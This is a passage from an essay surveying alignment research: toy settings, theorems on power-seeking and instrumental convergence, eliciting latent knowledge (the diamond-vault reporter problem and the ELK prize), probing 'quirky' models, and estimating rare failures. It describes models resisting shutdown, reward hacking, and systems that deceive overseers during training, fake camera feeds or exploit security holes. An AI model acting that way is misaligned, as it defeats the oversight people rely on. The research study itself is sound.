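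Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with an idealised model in which training changes only how often each character appears. Give character i a score sᵢ, and let its share of the answers be

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If rᵢ is the average reward that character i earns in training, then following the gradient of the overall average reward r̄ changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

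Suppose Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob gets none. With equal shares, r̄ is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Bob's skill on B questions doesn't affect these rates, because training never includes any. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every character with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If two characters tie for the highest reward but one starts with a larger share, its share grows relative to the other's. In this model, ambiguous training therefore strengthens whichever goal the system already leaned towards.

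The researchers measured 40% accuracy for an even mix, while the predicted figure is 30%. They traced the gap to always taking the model's most likely answer in their main tests, which exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, as predicted.

Accuracy under the untrained label also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The same happened when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. Accuracy fell, but not all the way to zero, when the characters reasoned in different languages, English and Chinese, instead of having different names. After training on the Chinese reasoner's questions, the model occasionally switched back to English on the other character's questions and got a few right.

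In another version, the labels were years, and the researchers trained first on 2025 questions and then on 2026 ones. Each round fixed the answers for the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The researchers had written three characters that all refused 2027 questions, so training had no better one to select. This limits what the result shows about relying on regular retraining.

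Barzdukas and colleagues planted the failure in every version, whereas nobody taught the CoinRun agent to go right. Their experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do to a model that already contains such characters, but not whether ordinary training on text produces them.

### Judging a toy setting

A good toy setting should contain one worry and little else. One of the gridworlds tests safe exploration by having an agent on an island reach a goal without touching the water. When *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* repeated this test, small models learned to walk into the water. They had apparently mistaken it for the goal, since both ended the episode, though the behavior looked reckless. Ending the episode early also saved them the penalty for each further step. Their low score therefore reflected both a safety problem and a failure to understand the map.

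The rival explanations should also lead to visibly different behaviour. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent scores well on the hidden measure if it doesn't avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum, so it seems to accept being switched off. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and after a shutdown it concluded that it had collected the object. Without the reasoning, an experimenter couldn't have told whether the model accepted shutdown or misunderstood the tile. CoinRun's permeable wall is valuable because an agent that has learned to go right behaves visibly differently there from one that has learned to go to the wall.

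Finally, the researchers should state what they left out. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model stands in for a human supervisor, and readers need to know how the two differ. Leike and colleagues listed several problems missing from their gridworlds, including scalable oversight, and explained that these were harder to build on a grid, not less important. Barzdukas and colleagues listed three simplifications: the artificial labels, the spoken names and the simple questions. They could relax each one separately but had trouble relaxing them together, so their results don't show whether the effect would persist with all three relaxed.

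## Power-seeking: replacing a worry with a theorem

The shutdown problem starts from the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the broader prediction that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with nearly any goal. Bostrom's version became known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an extreme example in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computers.

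Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador thought people who worried about AI seeking power were projecting human drives onto machines. The disagreement was hard to settle, partly because nobody had said how to count goals or measure power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace this worry with a theorem, which required exact definitions of "power", "seek" and "most goals".

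### Defining the words

Turner and colleagues described the world as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of states and, in each state, actions that lead to other states, perhaps with some randomness. A goal is a reward function that gives every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. They took an intelligent agent to be one that follows an *optimal policy*, which earns the most total reward possible.

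They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and tying them up takes it away. To measure the power of a state s, imagine drawing many reward functions R from some distribution D. For each one, work out V\*, the most total reward an agent could earn starting from s, and then take the average:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

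The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end, such as being switched off, collects that one state's reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state will pick the better of the two, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4.

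An action *seeks* more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so an agent that enters a room to fetch a book counts as seeking power if the room has more exits than the one next door.

"Most goals" was the hardest to define. There are infinitely many reward functions, and the answer depends on which ones the researcher considers likely. If D contains only a goal that rewards being switched off, the formula gives the off state the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. They call the resulting collection an *orbit*. Something holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many goals count for it as against it, leaving out those that do neither.

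### Counting goals in the smallest example

An agent stands at a junction. If it goes left, it ends up in state X for good. If it goes right, it can choose between two end states, Y and Z. Suppose the agent is so patient that only its final state matters, and that the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible goals:

| X | Y | Z | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
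| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Right wins by four votes to two. In a larger world nobody could list all the goals, but a symmetry argument gives the same result without a list:

1. Take any goal that favours going left. It must give X a higher reward than Y or Z.
2. Swap the rewards of X and Y. Now Y has the highest reward, so the new goal favours going right.
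3. Swapping them again brings back the original goal, so two different left-favouring goals can't turn into the same right-favouring one.
4. There are therefore at least as many goals that favour right as favour left. The goals that rank Z highest are left over, since the swap never produces them, so right wins outright.

If an agent could reach 99 other end states by staying on, and all the rewards differ, being switched off is best for only one in a hundred of the reshuffled goals. The general theorem is weaker. It guarantees that at least as many reshuffled goals favor the larger set of outcomes as favor the smaller one, and that more do under a further condition. Turner and colleagues left open whether the tendency must be stronger in a world with a million ways to swap the smaller set into the larger than in a world with one.

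### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes. An outcome may be a single state or a cycle of states that the agent repeats. Optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and if a further condition keeps these outcomes separate from the others.

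In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. So not dying straight away is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. A related result also covers impatient agents, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

Optimal agents don't always seek power, even as the paper defines it. Suppose one path leads to three end states, and a shorter path leads to only two of them. The longer path has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But with random rewards, one of the two shared end states is the best in two cases out of three, and then the agent should take the shorter path. Turner and colleagues therefore had to find conditions under which keeping options open is also the best way to reach a goal.

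### Translating the theorem back

It is useful to restate any formal result in plain words and compare it with the worry it replaced. Here the result is roughly that, across all the ways of reshuffling a goal's rewards, the best plan for a perfect and very patient planner leads to the part of the world with more places to end up at least as often as to the part with fewer. This differs in several ways from the original worry that advanced AI systems would take power away from people.

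| The worry | The theorem |
|---|---|
| An AI system that somebody has trained | A planner that always finds the best policy |
| The goals such a system is likely to have | Every reshuffling of a goal, each with one vote |
| Power over people | More possible outcomes, in a model that needn't contain any people |

Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, early on summarised his results as showing that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he admitted that this "isn't quite what my current results show". He softened the wording because both sides of one of his equations depended on the same variable, which made the connection he claimed partly circular.

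The paper states that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But its title is easier to remember than that caveat, and some readers took the paper as proof of a central argument for AI risk.

### Agents that don't plan perfectly

Another alignment researcher told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The researcher argued that the best possible policy for the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computing power, so it would be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner answered that physicists start with a simplified model and add complications later. He has since said he was very wrong to disagree.

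Turner also thinks the paper encouraged a mistake about reward. Training uses reward to change how an agent behaves, but the agent doesn't have to end up wanting reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned reward only for coins but learned to run to the right. Knowing which policy would earn the most reward may therefore help little in predicting what a trained agent will do. He still believes the theorems are relevant to agents that compare plans using a goal of their own.

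Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption of perfect planning in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A rule is *retargetable* if changing the setting can switch it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, the rule reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. The result does apply to agents that settle for any plan that is good enough, and to agents that usually, but not always, pick the better plan.

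This is a good answer to the complaint that real agents aren't optimal. But the number rule is hardly intelligent, and it doesn't pursue anything. As with a capable planner, most of its settings lead to the same outcome, which matters only if training is likely to produce those settings.

### Which goals would training produce?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn very little about any actual agent from counting reshuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reshufflings in which a crime ranks highest, without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, if developers train an agent on reasonably good data, the values it ends up with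 are not a random reshuffling of the ones they intended. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that some reshuffled goals are likelier than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the best reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered only changes to a goal that leave the rewards in training the same. Suppose that during training an agent was never switched off and never saw a storeroom that it will come across after deployment. In their model, the agent visits the off state once, but it can stay in the storeroom and collect the reward there repeatedly. The numbers below are invented and use a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so a reward repeated at every step forever is worth ten times a single one.

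| Goal the agent might have learned | Total from being switched off | Total from staying in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Off state 5, storeroom 0.3 | **5** | 3 |
| The same rewards swapped | 0.3 | **50** |
| Off state 5, storeroom 1 | 5 | **10** |

All three goals fit the training data equally well, because training never included either state. An agent with the first goal accepts shutdown, but swapping the two rewards makes it resist. An agent with the third goal also prefers to stay on, even though that goal assigns the off state five times the reward of the storeroom. The red doors example had the same problem, and here the new situation is shutdown.

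Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal that fits its rewards. Their argument also requires that the agent not lean strongly towards the harmless goals among those that fit. Thorstad could reply that a language model does lean that way, because it has learned from so much human writing about right and wrong. Counting the goals that fit can't settle this. The experiment with Alice and Bob suggests that ambiguous training strengthens whatever tendency a model already has, so the result depends heavily on that tendency.

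Thorstad's other objection, which he calls Dreamland, is about how to count outcomes. It can be seen in the junction example if X is replaced with five states that the agent can move between but never leave, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. There are now seven end states, and if their rewards all differ, going left is best for five-sevenths of the reshuffled goals, whereas before it was best for only a minority. Yet for the people outside, an agent that counts sheep for ever is much the same as one that is switched off.

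Defenders of the theorem then face an awkward choice. If agents would prefer Dreamland, developers could make them safe by offering it. If a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

A defender can reply that only differences an agent might care about should count. Turner has sketched versions of the theorem in which goals depend on features of a state, such as the shapes of the objects in it, and the result carries over if the features have the right symmetry. Common sense suggests to me that the world outside probably contains far more that a trained system could care about than a collection of imaginary sheep does. But that is an assumption about what trained systems value, and the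 theorem was supposed to hold without one.

### From keeping options open to harming people

The step from avoiding shutdown to causing a catastrophe has the least mathematical support. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Whether it does depends partly on the agent's surroundings. In *lower stakes alignment scenario*, Turner imagines an AI system in the other half of the universe. Even if its goals were terrible, it would have no general reason to seek power over the people in this half.

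Thorstad points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek power even if getting it meant permanently disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people might be unable to stop a system that already planned to do this, and doesn't show that a system would plan to.

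Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gave agents randomly selected desires and asked what rational choice alone would favour. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance and another towards keeping one's desires as they are. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the idea behind the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found some tendency to preserve options, but that he doubts this gives an agent a reason to disempower people. A world without people might offer fewer options, since there would be fewer agents to deal with.

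One reply is that training may not select goals at random. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a system that has the wrong goals but knows its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well during training. This earns it a high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. If this happens, training could favour the goals for which power is useful, and a system might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. This is only an argument about what training might do, however, and they call the final step, in which such systems gain enough power to threaten humanity, speculation.

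In another reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it often predicts little, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. A large fortune and a seat in parliament, for instance, are each useful for things the other isn't. It predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. So an agent's modest behaviour in ordinary situations may be a poor guide to what it would do with such a chance. Thorstad would still ask why the agent should find world domination appealing, since most people don't.

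### What language models do

Evidence about language models is relevant to the worry even where the theorem doesn't apply to them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This counts against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But the test was informal and covered only what a model says, and models can behave worse than their answers suggest, as the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did.

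The shutdown experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested models' actions. Some models resisted shutdown, as the informal claim would predict, though much of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions. Neither those experiments nor the later multiple-choice tests by Thornley and colleagues showed a model gathering resources or influence it didn't need for its task, which would be closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

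Instrumental convergence is also a claim about many different goals, whereas Schlatter and colleagues gave every model the same kind of task. A more direct test would keep the model and the situation fixed and change the goal. The symmetry argument suggests comparing a version of the task in which the model does better by staying on with one in which the rewards are swapped, so that it does better by letting somebody switch it off. A model that resisted shutdown only in the first version would be treating survival as a means to its goal, as the thesis predicts. If it resisted in both, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps a habit learned in training or a misunderstanding of the task.

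## Eliciting latent knowledge: telling stories about how each proposal fails

Turner's theorems concern agents in general, however they were produced, while Paul Christiano starts with the method that produces them. In *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that he really didn't want his AI system to strategically deceive him and resist his attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this depends mostly on things nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would be safe whatever the answers turned out to be.

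Paul Christiano proposes a training algorithm and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a deceptive system. He adds detail until the story either contradicts something he knows about the world or seems to hold up. If it holds up, he changes the algorithm and starts again. He also rejects any algorithm that makes the system much less competitive than an unsafe one, since somebody would probably build the unsafe one.

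A useful failure story describes what the model learned, why training would produce it, and how it leads to harm. A story in which the system meets a situation nobody foresaw and does something terrible fits every proposal, and is too vague to help anyone improve an algorithm. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a story is good enough to act on, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't.

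This test is very demanding, but it is quick because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes at 25% to 50%.

### From human feedback to imitative generalisation

Christiano's first algorithm uses human feedback. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show after any series of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly.

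In the failure story, the prediction model is more accurate than the raters' understanding of the world. The search picks a plan that gains influence in ways the raters can't see, then uses that influence to make the cameras show a fake future that looks better than any real one. To check the story, Christiano made it more specific. The system might open a security hole that people don't understand by editing some configuration files, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, but he found no contradiction in it.

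*Iterated amplification* gives the raters AI assistants that can point out what they missed. But a system trained on enough video may learn to predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. Training found this model of the world through an enormous search, which nobody can divide into pieces for the assistants to check. Developers must then either give up a valuable system or trust plans whose off-screen effects they can't examine.

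*Imitative generalisation* is meant to avoid this choice by searching only for models of the world that a person can understand and use to predict the same videos. Christiano imagined that the search finds a description of the world in terms of atoms, along with a way to read the camera data directly from them. The description doesn't identify which atoms make up a person or a computer. Adding that information would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out. Someone using the model could predict every pixel and still not know whether the camera had been hacked.

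This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But it was easy to fix, because it didn't depend on that level of detail. A real system has to reason roughly about much of the world, and its rough concepts may still be lower-level than ours, or just alien to us. People would have the same trouble finding the hacked camera in such a model.

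### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the remaining difficulty into a research problem. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate it well, so an AI system does. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose video looks good to people.

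A video can appear to show a diamond on its pedestal even if a thief has swapped it for a fake or hacked the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on having more cameras than a powerful system could fool.

The prediction model must already contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* somebody is going to hack the camera, the hack must appear somewhere in its calculations. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model uses but doesn't output. The problem is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

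Developers can train the reporter only where they know the answers, so they might start with a weak AI system whose tricks are obvious. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
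|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| Training: a weak system hacks the camera clumsily | No | No |
| Later: a powerful system hacks the camera perfectly, and the diamond is gone | No | **Yes** |

Write T for the translator, H for the simulator and L for the errors a reporter makes in training. If every training answer is correct, then

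$$L(T)=L(H)=0.$$

If people label even one hacked video wrongly, H copies their mistake and T doesn't, so H scores better. Even if they make no mistakes, nothing in the training data favours honesty. The problem resembles the red doors, except that one of the two things the reporter might learn is to predict what the people labelling the videos would say.

### Two rounds of the game

Christiano and colleagues organised their search as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad one. The builder can object that this world is impossible, and the breaker then has to supply more detail. To win, the breaker needs a clear case in which the model can interpret the question but gives a plainly wrong answer that its own calculations contradict. Borderline questions about what counts as tampering don't qualify.

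In one round, the builder tries to improve the training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

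The breaker answers with a better simulator that imitates a person careful enough to check all hundred weaknesses. This simulator makes no more errors in training than the translator does. Later, the AI system attacks the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The builder could have AI assistants teach people about transistors. But training a network to predict something may take far less compute than training one that can also explain it, so the assistants might not keep up with the predictor. If people instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, as in imitative generalisation, that model may have no concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*.

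In another round, the builder leaves the data unchanged and adds a regulariser, as researchers did for side effects. This one penalises some feature of the reporter. Since T and H make the same training errors, the builder only needs a penalty that is always lower for T.

Favoring simplicity seems promising, because H has to contain a whole model of human beliefs, while T only has to look things up. But T may grow more complicated as the prediction model does, while H stays the same size.

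The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the calculation done before it answers, including the reporter's own. The prediction model works out the theft before it works out the final video, so T can answer earlier than H, which needs the video.

The breaker imagines a thief who first hacks the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. To use made-up numbers, suppose the prediction model works out the hack by step 20, the theft by step 50 and the video by step 100.

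| Reporter | Earliest answer | Is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Step 50 | No |
| Human simulator that waits for the video | Step 100 | Yes |
| Reporter that answers "yes" once either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think so | **Step 20** | Yes |

After the hack, what people will believe is settled, but what will happen to the diamond is not. If stopping early saves computation in training without causing an error, the penalty can favour the third reporter, which is dishonest exactly when the hack succeeds.

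### A contest for builders

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to act as builders and propose ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry that didn't solve the problem still earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker had to think of a new one. An especially promising idea could win $50,000.

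The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that training could penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the prediction model's internal state has hardly changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast, until the screen goes up between two frames. The last two attempts are almost identical, but a human simulator switches its answer from "stolen" to "safe" because a viewer can no longer see the screen move.

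ARC's counterexample was a prediction model that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text of a sentence but may greatly change the world it describes, in which case an honest reporter's answers would have to change greatly too.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help another AI system with some task, since true information should be useful. The breaker replied that the reporter could pass along useful information in code. For example, it could use its answers about the dark side of the moon to send the other system unrelated information, and no person would know those answers were false.

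The contest turned a vague standard, that nobody can think of a plausible way for a proposal to fail, into a test that judges could apply to submissions. But the judges were also the people looking for failures, and they admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This may be because there are few good approaches, or because everyone had read the same report and started from its examples. No entry solved the problem in the worst case, and ARC later made a mathematical question about the presumption of independence central to its approach.

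### Using the game to find which terms need defining

Abram Demski, who won a prize for a proposal about causal interventions, thinks of the game as cooperative. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he described two people mapping the same set of plans. The builder tries not to dismiss a plan that would work, and the breaker tries not to accept one that wouldn't. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, the plan is probably worth stating more precisely.

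This helps explain why newcomers often misunderstand the claim that a system trained on rewards might seize control of its own reward signal. They take it to mean that researchers expect every such system to do so. Demski regards the claim as a breaker's move. It means that the rewards can't rule this out, because seizing the signal is also a way to get a high reward. A plan that relied on systems seizing the signal would be just as weak, since the breaker could ask what happens if they don't.

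The game doesn't have to be about the worst case either. For example, the builder might assume that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker might reply that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but with a billion coins the builder can safely ignore that possibility.

Demski also uses the game for deconfusion. He suggests playing it with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe until the player has a vague but plausible plan in plain English. The player then asks which words in the plan need a stricter definition before anyone can judge it, tries to define them, and checks whether the definitions contain more unclear words. Terms such as "agent", "optimisation" and "values" keep coming up. This gives a researcher a reason to define one term before another, because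 somebody's plan depends on it.

### Do the stories lead researchers astray?

Alexander Turner, commenting on Demski's post as TurnTrout, objected that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, which makes their proposals more and more contorted and may lead them to discard simple methods that would have worked.

Turner gave the example of a network that first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. The breaker suggests that the network might learn to pursue the reward process instead of diamonds. In Turner's experience, people then conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work. He would rather ask which training conditions lead to which result. Researchers could find the concepts that guide the network's decisions after imitation and observe which ones the rewards strengthen.

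Demski replied that the builder can argue that a counterexample is improbable. If the argument depends on something testable, the builder can test it as their next move. Turner agreed that the game could be productive if played this way, and said he had been criticising it as he remembered people playing it.

They still disagreed about how much a test would settle. Demski admitted that he is biased against experiments, because he doesn't see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. He compared doing so to judging the land beyond a hill by looking at the near side. The CoinRun experiments partly support both of them. A breaker could have worked out on paper that the agent might learn to run right, but only an experiment could show how much difference it makes to move the coin in a few training levels.

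Christiano anticipated the complaint that real networks don't simulate atoms or reason neatly from axioms, as the models in his stories do. He expects powerful models to contain steps that resemble these, mixed with much else. If a technique fails on the simple version, he doubts that adding complexity will make it work. A larger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part that people can understand, but also more likely to have parts they can't. This is a good reason to reject a technique that fails on a simple case, but it doesn't show that the failure would happen in practice.

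The other complaint is that nobody can produce a working algorithm on paper, and Christiano largely agrees. He expects practical work to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeds, and he put the chance that there will be no big theoretical insight at perhaps 50%. Theorists might show that an honest system costs more to train, for example, but researchers would have to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. He wants both kinds of work done in parallel.

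He also points out that cryptographers began with stories about how somebody might learn part of a secret. These stories gradually became exact definitions of security. But most of theoretical computer science moves past the story stage quickly, and a story about the world can never be as exact as a mathematical one.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story with two endings. It follows an imaginary AI company as its systems speed up AI research. Christiano adds detail to his stories to test whether they are possible, and one possible failure is enough for him to reject an algorithm. Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, so *AI 2027* can't rule out a policy in the same way. It raises questions about quantities and decisions, such as how much faster research would go if AI systems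 did most of the programming, what evidence of deception the company's managers would see, and who could order the managers to stop. Forecasters, economists and lawyers can work on these questions. The story of the vault raises a question for machine learning researchers about whether any training method favors the direct translator.

### Testing reporters on language models

To study this question, experimenters need a model that gives wrong answers although it has the information to give right ones, and they must know which answers are right. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a particular mistake if it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example,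 a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 21 + 34 = 65 true. The Bob in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues refuses questions instead.

The reporter was a *linear probe*, which multiplies the numbers in one layer of the network by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Since Alice is always right, a probe could fit the training data by learning either what is true or what the model is about to say. These correspond roughly to the two reporters in the vault.

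They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe had recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

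A probe trained to predict Bob's answers sets the floor, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling. On hard questions, their average AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

So the probes mostly learned what was true rather than what the model would say. This worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. The share of the gap that the best method recovered also varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to a high of 92%. These figures leave out two sets of questions where the floor and ceiling were too close for a reliable estimate.

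The choice of training data mattered too. Contrast-consistent search, a method that uses almost no labels, looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everybody's questions together.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when not to trust the model. They recorded the usual pattern of the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything far from it. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without learning from any examples of Bob's behaviour.

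These results make the direct translator look easier to find than the breaker's stories suggest. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and both he and Alice answer questions in terms people already understand. The experiment therefore leaves out the mismatch of concepts that defeated the builder. The scores are also averages, and reporting most thefts correctly gives poor protection if the AI system can search for the ones that are missed.

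Later work has varied what the model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. They could recover it from the model's inputs and outputs alone, and also from its internal activity, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision carried over reasonably well to other kinds of question. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the probe with a second persona, trained inside the same model, that can draw on the model's internal states.

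*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models with censored knowledge that nobody planted for an experiment. To choose a probe, the researchers tried ten instructions and every layer of each model, and tested the candidates on questions with known answers, including the standard TruthfulQA set. For Qwen3 32B, they chose layer 47. Someone guarding the diamond could choose a probe the same way, but could test it only on thefts that people can already detect.

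## Rare catastrophic behaviour: turning a worry into an estimation problem

A model may behave well in every test and still fail disastrously on an input nobody tried. Suppose a chatbot does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. If testers try a million random inputs, the chance that they see no failure at all is

$$(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.001}\approx 0.999.$$

They would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If users then send the chatbot a billion messages a day, it will fail about once a day.

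Sampling also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. If p is the true rate and N is the number of tests, the observed rate has a mean squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero without running any tests gives a squared error of p², so sampling is worse than guessing zero whenever p is below 1/N. In the example, its mean squared error is a thousand times larger.

A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives this as a reason to study a model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour.

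### Failure as an average

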